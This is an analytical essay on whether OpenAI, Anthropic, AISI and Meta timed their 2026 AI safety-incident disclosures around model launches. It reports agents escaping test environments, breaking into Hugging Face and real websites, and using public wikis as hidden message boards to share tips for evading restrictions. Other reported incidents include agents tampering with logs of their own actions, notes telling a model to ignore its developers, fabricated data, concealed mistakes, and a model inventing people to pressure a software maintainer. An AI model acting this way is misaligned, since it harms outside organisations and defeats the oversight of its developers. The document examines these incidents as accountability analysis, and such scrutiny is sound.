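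*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson's criticism that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next." It also includes OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson wanted AI companies to plan as slowly and carefully as nuclear power plants, with several layers of backup so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster.

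This complaint is about haste rather than choosing convenient dates. It supports the routine explanation for late disclosures, but the company still bears some responsibility because managers set the pace and could have hired more people to write incident reports.

Frequent launches also make timing harder to study. OpenAI published its four safety documents in the table between September 3 and November 17, or one every 25 days on average. If each accompanied a release, 14 of every 25 days fell in the week before a release or the week starting with one. More than half of all disclosures would then fall in those weeks even if OpenAI had chosen the dates at random.

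### Alarming findings as advertisements

Some critics think developers want people to notice the frightening parts of their safety reports. They see these warnings as a form of credit claiming, because a model that can plan blackmail or break into a bank must be clever enough to do a customer's work.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings about AI can be sincere and still help to sell the product, "intentional or not". He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that talk of extinction attracts investment while distracting people from the harm AI already does. On his account, the same warning would be both credit claiming and diversion.

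LeiTech, a Chinese technology outlet, applies the argument to system cards. It compares them to smartphone benchmark scores, which manufacturers learned to inflate for product launches, and infers that Anthropic meant the Opus 4 card as promotion because it was published on launch day. But developers customarily publish cards on launch day, so the date doesn't support this inference. LeiTech also claims that the reports provoked no public backlash, but the Opus 4 report did. Its observation that developers write at length about dramatic risks and little about voice-cloning fraud is more persuasive, and agrees with what Strauss and colleagues found about corporate research.

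Developers have accused each other of this. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's decision to offer its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations "clearly incredible marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), Altman compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. Less than five months later, OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities in much the same way. Either OpenAI adopted the marketing Altman had mocked, or it found that a developer with such a model has good reason to restrict it. The second explanation would make Altman's accusation less convincing.

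The developers answer that disclosure serves safety. Before the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic's Michael Gerstenhaber told Goldman that the company hoped to press all developers to improve safely, in a "race to the top". OpenAI said it restricted Astra to keep attackers from using its abilities, and admitted that the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. These answers are compatible with a commercial motive, because a company that leads on safety can also attract customers.

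A stronger defence comes from outside the companies. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to companies, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Others have left companies to warn people, apparently giving up millions of dollars.

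This evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the fear of AI to sell their products. It is much less informative about a particular launch, because someone who sincerely believes AI is dangerous can still let a marketing department choose which danger to mention first. *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, by the journalist Casey Newton (2026), takes a sensible middle position, calling the companies "lousy messengers" on safety but saying it would still be foolish to ignore them.

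### How to tell credit claiming from blame avoidance

A developer may publish a safety report on launch day either to hide a finding among other news or to show it off while more people are paying attention, so readers can't infer the motive from the date.

The kind of finding a developer publicizes is more informative about its motives. Some failures make a model look impressive because only a capable model could commit them, such as discovering an unknown flaw in a well-protected system. Others, such as inventing a legal citation, just make it look unreliable. A developer that wants credit would be expected to put impressive failures in its press briefings and leave embarrassing ones in the card, while one that fears blame would be expected to keep both out of the briefings. A developer that only wants to inform people would be expected to give the most space to whatever is likely to do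 the most harm.

By this standard, OpenAI's handling of Astra looks partly like credit claiming, because it briefed reporters on the model's hacking abilities two days before the launch. But those abilities were probably the most dangerous thing about the model, so an attempt simply to report the main risk would have looked similar. The decline in monitorability is a better test, since customers gain nothing from a model that is harder to supervise. Even here, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a flattering explanation, attributing the difficulty partly to more capable models needing fewer words to solve hard problems.

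Lost revenue is another clue to whether a safety warning is marketing. OpenAI delayed Astra and limited what most customers could do with it, which is expensive if the product would otherwise have sold well. A delay of several weeks is harder to dismiss as marketing than a warning in a press release, which costs little. But restricted access can also make a product more desirable, so an outsider would have to know how much revenue the company expected to lose. Managers' forecasts from before the decision would help more than later sales figures.

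The advertising theory also depends on frightening findings attracting buyers, which probably varies with the product. A security firm may want a model that can break into computer systems. But Serazio's joke that a model able to end civilisation can surely handle some work emails fits the Opus 4 case badly. In that test, the model used a company's emails to blackmail an engineer, which is unlikely to attract a business looking for an email assistant.

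An experiment could test directly whether an alarming safety finding works as an advertisement. Researchers could randomly assign business customers to see the same launch page with or without the finding, then ask what each would pay. If customers who saw the finding would pay less, it would be a bad advertisement. Developers might still use it as one by mistake, just as managers may be wrong to think that bad news gets less attention on Fridays.

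## OpenAI's incident disclosures and model launches in 2026

Incident disclosures reveal more than system cards about whether a developer picks convenient dates for safety disclosures, because a system card comes out with its model. OpenAI made several incident disclosures between July and September 2026, before and after the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

### The dates

| Date | What became public | When OpenAI learned of it | Disclosure lag | Who spoke first |
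|---|---|---|---|---|
| By July 12 | Launch of GPT-5.6 | – | – | – |
| July 16 | Break-in at Hugging Face | From the announcement | – | Hugging Face |
| July 20 | An internal model had escaped a test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Not public | Unknown | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI's models were behind the break-in | July 20, after an alert on July 19 | 1 day | OpenAI |
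| August 26 | OpenAI had missed warning signs before the break-in | Late May and June 27 | About 3 months and 60 days | OpenAI |
| September 3 | Launch of GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – |
| September 4 | Agents had used a German wiki as a message board; OpenAI confirmed this on September 5 | Probably by June 21 | About 76 days to the confirmation | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| September 16 | Six further incidents | Not public; the earliest happened in October 2025 | Unknown | OpenAI |
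| September 28 | OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Not public | Unknown | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| November 17 | Launch of GPT-6.2 | – | – | – |

The first launch, that of GPT-5.6, took place no later than July 12, when OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded complaints from developers who had lost files.

OpenAI had at least some choice over the timing of its disclosures on July 20, July 21, August 26 and September 16. None of them falls in the seven days before a launch or the seven days starting with one, so they neither support nor contradict the launch-window hypothesis. The August report came one day too early to fall in the week before a launch, and it would count against the hypothesis if the windows were ten days long. The wiki incident is excluded because outsiders chose when to disclose it, although it is the case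 in which OpenAI stayed silent through a launch.

### The Hugging Face admission

OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment by July 9 and were inside Hugging Face's servers from July 11 to 13. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after the announcement, but only as a customer asking whether it had lost any data. An internal alert on July 19 prompted staff to check their own agents' activity. They found the connection on July 20, and OpenAI told the public on July 21.

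OpenAI had seen warnings well before then. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27 and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The lag would be 24 days if counted from that alarm. But the Hugging Face break-in had not happened yet, so OpenAI could have disclosed only a precursor that its staff had misjudged.

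One day is a very short lag, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. When it approached Hugging Face on July 20, it learned that Hugging Face had already found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers in its investigation. In the earlier calculation, waiting was the better choice only if the chance of exposure was below one-third. Here it was probably close to certain, so a company that cared only about its reputation would have published as quickly as a candid one.

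The wording of OpenAI's admission is more revealing than its date. OpenAI (2026) called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged other defenders to apply for access to its models. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, called the statement "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". In Weaver's terms, Hutchins was accusing OpenAI of claiming credit for something it should have apologised for.

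On July 20, the day before, OpenAI described the model that had posted on GitHub, which Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treated as a separate incident. thezvi wrote that OpenAI kept that disclosure off its official account for fear of the same accusation, that it was self-promotional hype. That may well be the reason, but keeping it off the account also meant that fewer people saw it, which is the aim of Hood's low-profile strategy. The two disclosures probably came a day apart by chance, since OpenAI can hardly have written a detailed account of one incident in the hours after it discovered its part in another.

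Unlike the politicians in Hood's study, who tended to begin by denying the problem, OpenAI acknowledged it from the start, but became more careful about which models it linked to the break-in. On July 21 it said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fortune (2026) described as the company's most powerful public model, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said that the second model was an internal prototype never meant for release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

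The July statement was accurate and was good news for Astra, but it concerned only Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI disclosed that a model from Astra's family had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems on July 19, using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI stressed that this model had been trained differently from Astra and was not intended for release. When it made the July statement, OpenAI may not yet have worked out what happened on July 19. If it had, it gave customers a reassuring fact and held back a less reassuring one for four weeks. But it disclosed the July 19 incident eight days before it launched Astra, which suggests that it wasn't trying to hide the incident from Astra's customers.

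### A damaging report eight days before a launch

On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the break-in. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research released their own 91-page analysis the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's report described the missed alarms and showed that the company didn't learn of its agents' break-in until a week after it happened. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's accompanying post, called the incident a "warning shot" that should never have occurred.

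This fits Weaver's account badly. A company that feared blame more than it wanted credit would have had good reason to hold the report for another ten days, until reviewers had formed their view of Astra. OpenAI had not given an exact date for the report, so it could have delayed briefly without breaking a promise.

The time needed to investigate explains the report's date better. OpenAI had promised a report within weeks, and by early August it had searched more than seven billion log records and used three million hours of computing on specialised chips. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost at $4 million to $15 million. Two employees had already presented much of the story at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. Just over five weeks from discovery to a full report doesn't seem slow for an investigation of that size.

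Outsiders also limited how long OpenAI could wait. Fortune (2026) reported that on July 23 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident while executives at other AI companies were demanding details. Hugging Face published a 23-page account at the end of July, and OpenAI provided seven bullet points alongside it, according to Fortune (2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of the report. METR and Redwood also had their own report to publish, and they would know whether OpenAI had asked them to delay or rush it.

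Blame avoidance can still explain an early report. In Hood's terms, OpenAI may have been drawing a line, so that by launch day the break-in would be old news and the company could point to a list of fixes. OpenAI's August 26 post mentioned the upcoming Astra model and the stronger safeguards the company was building partly because of the break-in. OpenAI then used the incident in its launch material to show how much better Astra behaved. But OpenAI left out the wiki incident, which it would have included if it had wanted all its bad news out before the launch.

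The launch date may also have depended on the report. Axios reported on August 26 that OpenAI was delaying Astra while it re-examined its safety practices. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted by thezvi, said that Astra's training had stopped for two weeks. If managers refused to launch Astra until the investigation was complete, the report would come shortly before the launch even if nobody had considered news coverage. Minutes of the meeting that set the launch date would show whether this happened, which can't be determined from the dates alone.

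Hood's agency strategies fit this episode better than any theory about its timing. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, which excluded the July 19 breach of OpenAI's own systems. It gave their researchers a few days in its offices. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said these terms ruled out a genuinely independent investigation. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that such groups depend on the company for future access.

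These objections are good because a narrow review by respected outsiders can protect a company from awkward questions about everything else. OpenAI seems to have set limits that suited it but given the investigators real freedom within them. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including that agents had tampered with records of their own actions. METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

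OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Hood lists reorganisation as a way to make a responsible office disappear. But companies reorganise for many other reasons, and this short summary is too little evidence to establish why OpenAI did.

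### The German wiki

The wiki was almost abandoned, with about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI's agents first wrote to it on May 24, and a volunteer moderator began deleting their posts on June 2. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16 (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). SiliconANGLE reported that IP addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared in the wiki's records on June 21. The editing stopped the next day, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2. Someone at OpenAI had therefore probably seen the posts 76 days before the company confirmed the incident.

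Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter reported the incident on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and "kept it under wraps" while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look at such activity more widely but had met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers.

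OpenAI replied that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". Willison noticed that this denial is narrow. It covers the lawyers but not the other people who allegedly resisted, and it doesn't address whether officials kept the incident quiet. Some retellings overstate the allegations. Nolan, for example, wrote that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet, a stronger claim than any in the Reuters story.

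OpenAI gave its own reason for waiting in a September 5 statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full. The company said it had considered the wiki incident "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared" in earlier publications, and argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases. It didn't say when it had learned of the incident, and it didn't immediately answer when Satter asked why it had waited.

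Each explanation works better for a different part of the 76 days. The Hugging Face crisis can't explain the first month, because OpenAI didn't learn of it until July 20. Routine explains that month fairly well, since staff who thought of misalignment as a research subject would have stopped the agents and perhaps saved the example for a paper.

Routine is a much less convincing explanation for OpenAI's silence in August. By then journalists were asking whether its agents had broken into anything else, and two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to ask whether the company knew of similar cases. Ryan said that OpenAI had refused to answer. A company may not think to disclose an incident it regards as minor, but it can hardly overlook one when a legislator asks about it. The silence in August fits Hood's low-profile strategy well, particularly if Reuters's sources were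 right.

The claim that OpenAI had already shared similar cases is partly true. TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* argues that OpenAI published categories of risk but withheld instances of them. That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI had described a particular model's escape and GitHub post on July 20. But the wiki incident went well beyond a model posting on GitHub. Agents made more than 15,000 edits to somebody else's website and swapped tips for cheating and for evading OpenAI's restrictions. If OpenAI saw the two cases as alike, it could easily have published a paragraph about the wiki.

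The August 26 technical report was an obvious place to disclose the wiki activity. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and wouldn't have belonged in the report. Yet the report does include a May episode in which agents used other people's login details on Hugging Face's site, even though OpenAI described it as coming from an unrelated research workload. That episode at least involved Hugging Face, so the spokesperson's distinction is defensible, but it also kept the most embarrassing remaining incident out of a document that OpenAI presented as a thorough account.

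Willison doubted that a cover-up made sense, because the evidence was on public websites. Many people could have found it, so by the earlier calculation early disclosure was the better choice. But for two months nobody outside the company publicly connected the posts with OpenAI, and an official could easily have thought that nobody would. The researchers who eventually made the connection found the posts only because they were looking for rogue agents. If Reuters's informants were right, at least some officials recognised the problem and misjudged the risk of exposure, so the silence wasn't only a failure to see what the posts were.

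The story broke the day after Astra's launch, but OpenAI didn't choose that date. The researchers had found the posts in late August, and both they and Reuters refused to show OpenAI the report before publication. Nothing suggests that they picked launch week to get the most attention, which a company might want to avoid, and OpenAI had declined on September 1 to say when Astra would come out.

OpenAI had analysed some of the researchers' material by Thursday, September 3, the day of the launch, and could have announced the incident that afternoon, before anyone else did. Research on stealing thunder suggests that this would have helped its credibility, but it would also have brought the wiki into coverage of Astra. OpenAI waited until Saturday, in the middle of the Labor Day weekend. The holiday may have reduced the number of readers, although a company trying to exploit it would have waited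 until the story was more than a day old.

OpenAI's replies resemble the staged retreat that Hood and colleagues looked for in politicians. On Friday it said it couldn't meaningfully respond to a report it hadn't seen. On Saturday it admitted the incident and wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards", which spread responsibility for the missing standard across the whole field. Weaver's term for spreading blame this way is "circling the wagons". The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed a standard, the EU's code of practice, though the wiki incident fits none of the code's categories cleanly. Eleven days later Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said that models had improved faster than expected but that "there are also things internally that we can change and improve". Three statements in 12 days are a small sample, and OpenAI was also learning more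 about the incident during that time.

The launch did not draw attention away from the wiki incident. On September 9 the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) released a letter that cited both the incident and OpenAI's admission that Astra was "less monitorable". On the same day Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that researchers had found more than ten other websites the agents had used. Astra made the story more newsworthy, because a company that had just lost track of its agents was now selling a model that was harder to monitor. Ruberry (2026) noted in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses, so ordinary customers could read about the wiki before they could use the model.

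The date on which OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission could still change this assessment. The Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it a report but wouldn't say when. If the report arrived in July or August, OpenAI had recognised the incident as reportable while treating it in public as ordinary research. If it arrived after September 4, OpenAI's claim that it hadn't seen the incident as special is more believable, but it is less likely that the company complied with the EU's rules.

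### Six more incidents

OpenAI had promised a reporting framework within weeks, and it published one on September 16 with reports of six more incidents. In one, an unreleased model from Astra's family wrote itself notes that included instructions to ignore its developers' messages. Fried and Sabin reported that OpenAI had found 27 such notes. In others, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, looked for other people's login details, or invented earnings data that they couldn't find. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and made up missing historical figures.

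As far as outsiders know, nobody had forced OpenAI to disclose these six. But it had reason to expect exposure, because researchers had just shown that they could find its agents' traces without its help. Twight's theory predicts that an organisation will start managing blame when it expects exposure, whether or not it is launching anything. The disclosures would also be consistent with a sincere change of policy after an embarrassing week.

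The presentation may have softened the news. Publishing six incidents together usually leads to one day of headlines rather than six, and a new procedure gives reporters something positive to write about. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) mentioned the framework before the incidents in its headline. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (ABC News, 2026) put the behaviour first and the promise to track it second. Fried and Sabin's headline mentioned only the incidents.

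However, nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted the story to go unnoticed. Fried and Sabin's article came out at 6 p.m. Eastern time and quoted an interview with Chen, so OpenAI had evidently spoken to them beforehand. The previous weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a pause in developing the most advanced models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed the call. Such news competes with safety disclosures for coverage but also makes editors more interested in them.

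The incident involving Astra's family raises the most serious question about timing, because OpenAI disclosed it 13 days after it began selling Astra. If staff had found the notes by August, business customers could reasonably ask why OpenAI hadn't told them before the launch. But the delay was unavoidable if staff found the notes only when they reviewed old records after the wiki story. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing the date an employee first noticed each incident.

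### How the disclosure procedure works

When an employee flags a case, reviewers place it on one of three tracks: "ready for disclosure" (publication within six business days), "minor investigation" (within 12) or "larger investigation", a slower track generally for complex cases involving other organisations. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation is complete. It may delay publishing details because of security, legal obligations or the duty to let others repair a flaw first.

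OpenAI says the procedure favours transparency even when an incident's significance is uncertain. That is an improvement on the rule it had apparently applied to the wiki, under which similarity to an earlier case was a reason not to publish.

Reviewers still have considerable control over publication dates because they choose the track. If an employee flags a case ten business days before a launch and reviewers classify it the same day, the first track would require OpenAI to publish at least four business days before the launch, while the second would allow it to publish two business days after. To use the second track, reviewers need only decide that one more question deserves checking, which is probably true in most cases.

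If an employee had flagged the wiki posts on Monday, June 22, the procedure's first track would have required publication by June 30, and its second by July 9, allowing for the Independence Day holiday. Both dates come before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 11. OpenAI has acknowledged that the leaders who handled its security incident on July 5 didn't know about a similar message board inside the company. A public post about agents leaving one another messages might have alerted them.

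But the wiki belonged to someone else, and cases involving third parties generally go on the slow track, so the procedure might not have set a firm deadline for the incident that led OpenAI to write it. The permitted delays could also cover almost any serious case, since an agent that breaks into another company's systems immediately raises legal questions.

Employees can appeal a decision not to disclose, but only to senior leaders, who are also responsible for a launch's success. Outsiders don't see the cases that reviewers reject, so a low number of disclosures could mean that models behaved well or that reviewers set a high threshold for disclosure. Publishing the number of flagged cases each quarter, with the share on each track, would let outsiders tell which without revealing sensitive details.

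Weaver would recognise a promise like this as a limit that an organisation accepts before it is tempted. But OpenAI made the promise when disclosure was already unavoidable, and can change it at will. The first serious test of the promise would be an incident that staff flag in the two weeks before a major launch.

### The model OpenAI didn't launch

Reuters reported on September 28, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

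Hood would call this abstinence. The choice was expensive because OpenAI's competitors were releasing models every few weeks, so it is better evidence of caution than any blog post. OpenAI could also claim credit for restraint, and it risked little blame because no customer had used the model. That may be why a senior employee could discuss this failure openly, although the company had said nothing about the wiki for months.

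The shelving of GPT-6.1 also gave customers who had bought GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier reason to wonder whether its faults had the same origin as those of its intended successor. The disclosure came too late to affect the launch reviews. OpenAI could hardly have disclosed the results earlier if it tested GPT-6.1 in September, but nobody outside the company knows when the tests took place.

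OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 on November 17, 50 days after the shelving became public. No incident disclosure in the table falls within a week of that launch. That month, OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, which is consistent with the decision on GPT-6.1.

### The October dismissals

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

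The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and details of how its models broke into computers are among the most dangerous. But restricting information is also one of Hood's low-profile strategies for avoiding blame, and a company could use the same rules for both purposes. Knowing what the researchers told METR, and how the company treated staff who broke the same rules while sharing something flattering, would help to settle which account is right. October 9 was the Friday before a holiday weekend. Press officers recommend such days for bad news, but one working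 day in five is a Friday, so the timing could be a coincidence. The story was also unlikely to go unnoticed, because three dismissed researchers were willing to talk to reporters.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could affect future disclosures, because OpenAI's procedure starts with an employee who flags a case. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January, urges staff to report concerns even if they aren't sure anyone has done wrong, but people who have just watched colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over information may hesitate. Even in August, a former employee told Forlini that friends at the company had become tight-lipped about the Hugging Face incident.

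Frightened staff are also less likely to expose an incident the company keeps quiet. In the earlier calculation, immediate publication was only just the better choice when eight people each had a 5% chance of revealing the incident. If the dismissals halve each person's chance, the risk of exposure falls from 34% to 18%, and a company that cares only about its reputation would do better to wait until after the launch.

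## How one developer's disclosure prompted others in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meta reported incidents within a week of that. One explanation is that OpenAI's admission reduced the blame for similar failures and made other companies' silence look suspicious, as the theory of disclosure clustering predicts. Another is that OpenAI's admission showed its rivals what to look for, and they found intrusions they hadn't known about.

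| Date | What became public | When the organisation learned of it | How it found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI's models were behind the Hugging Face break-in | July 20 | An internal alert |
| July 30 | Three intrusions by Anthropic's models, the earliest from April | July 23 to 24 | A search of past tests |
| August 4 | Models had acted against real people and organisations in a test by AISI | July 28 | Security monitoring |
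| August 4 | One of OpenAI's models took part in AISI's incident, and OpenAI's models had also broken into a website in another company's test | August 3 and July 29 | Messages from the two testers |
| August 5 | A Meta model had hacked another company | Not public | Not public |
| September 9 | A fourth intrusion by an Anthropic model, from January | August or early September | A second search |
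| October 23 | Fuller analyses of AISI's incident by AISI and Anthropic | – | – |

The five statements from July 21 to August 5 resulted from only three faults. One was the flaw that let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face, and another was the design of AISI's test. The third was that Irregular, an Israeli startup that tests models for several developers, mistakenly left Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's models connected to the internet. Anyone who treats the five statements as independent decisions will overestimate how strongly disclosures cluster.

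### Anthropic's search

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on July 23 in response to OpenAI's post. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. On the first day it found suspicious records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday, July 27, and the public that Thursday.

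In each case Anthropic had asked a model to attack a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. The model did have access, and attacked real systems instead. In the most serious incident it got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data.

These dates fit Anthropic's explanation but don't prove it. A company that had known of the intrusions since April could also have announced a search two days after a rival's admission and claimed to find what it already knew about. That seems unlikely, because managers who knew in April that the tests were connected to the internet would have had to let later models go on attacking real companies when they could have closed the connection without publicity. A more junior employee might still have seen an odd record and thought little of it, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with an alarm in June.

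How likely that is depends on how many records anyone read. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test records. The three incidents involved six runs, or one in 23,501. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. With a 10% sample, it would have been 47%. Anthropic didn't say how large its sample was.

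Dated search logs would support Anthropic's account, especially if they show Irregular's tests as one group among many. An alert, an employee complaint or an email from Irregular before July 21 would weaken it considerably. METR, which also examined OpenAI's break-in, may be able to check. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. OpenAI had restricted METR to one week in July.

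The fourth incident also suggests that Anthropic really was searching. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first search had missed a set of records, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for METR. If Anthropic had known of all four intrusions and was using OpenAI's admission as cover, it would have done better to disclose them together in July than to draw attention to the subject again in September. It could have hoped that the fourth would never come out, but it had little reason to hide that incident, since its preliminary view was that the fourth was no worse than the others.

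Not knowing about such behaviour is a poor defence. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that the developers had taken so long to notice it and hadn't monitored their models in real time.

### Finding an incident and publishing it

Both explanations can be right, because one is about why Anthropic found the intrusions and the other is about why it disclosed them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could have helped them privately and said nothing in public.

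OpenAI's admission had made it less damaging for Anthropic to publish its own. Fortune (2026) noted in its first sentence that Anthropic's news came just days after OpenAI's. Anthropic encouraged the comparison by commending OpenAI for publishing and then listing the differences: Anthropic had found its incidents itself, its models had used an open connection rather than an unknown flaw, and its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic's disclosure roughly fits the model of Acharya and colleagues, in which a company discloses after a rival because its own news is milder than people would otherwise assume.

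Anthropic also urged other developers to search their records. That is good advice because it would help find victims who didn't know they had been hacked. It would also suit a company that wanted more competitors to share the embarrassment.

### A message from a shared tester

OpenAI's own case is better evidence that one disclosure can lead to others by prompting the discovery of new incidents. Two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests and had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI's July 21 admission had therefore led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of another intrusion by its own models. Irregular can confirm when it sent the message, so the date doesn't depend only on OpenAI's account.

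OpenAI (2026) published this incident six days later, on August 4. AISI had told OpenAI about its own incident the day before and was about to publish a report naming GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI was going to face questions that day anyway. Adding the Irregular case did OpenAI little further harm, particularly as Anthropic had already described the same fault.

Irregular published *Addressing Recent Incidents* only after all its customers had commented publicly, and wrote that it had waited "out of respect for their respective processes". Companies rarely admit to timing an announcement around those of other companies. The reason is respectable, because a tester that revealed a customer's incident first might break a confidence, but Irregular also depends on those customers for its income.

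### AISI's own discovery

AISI found its incident without a search like Anthropic's. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, models had taken 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Five other models, used in 44 of the runs, stayed within the limits. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

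The unauthorised actions had begun only on July 25, so AISI can't have been holding back an old incident until someone else disclosed one. Its report appeared so soon after OpenAI's and Anthropic's either by chance or because testers were giving the same generation of models similar tasks with the usual safeguards switched off. AISI's own incident then prompted it to search its records, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* puts the number scanned at about 40,000.

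### Meta, Google and xAI

On August 5, the news site The Information reported that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during a test, and Meta confirmed it the same day, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta also launched Muse Code, its first coding agent, that day. Osmonbekov placed the report and confirmation a day after the launch, but CNN, as quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), agrees with Reuters. Because a journalist forced the disclosure, its date is weak evidence of what Meta would have chosen.

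The date Meta learned of the incident isn't public. If Irregular told Meta and OpenAI on the same day, Meta had known for a week when it launched a product meant to work unsupervised. That would be awkward, but AISI took at least that long to publish.

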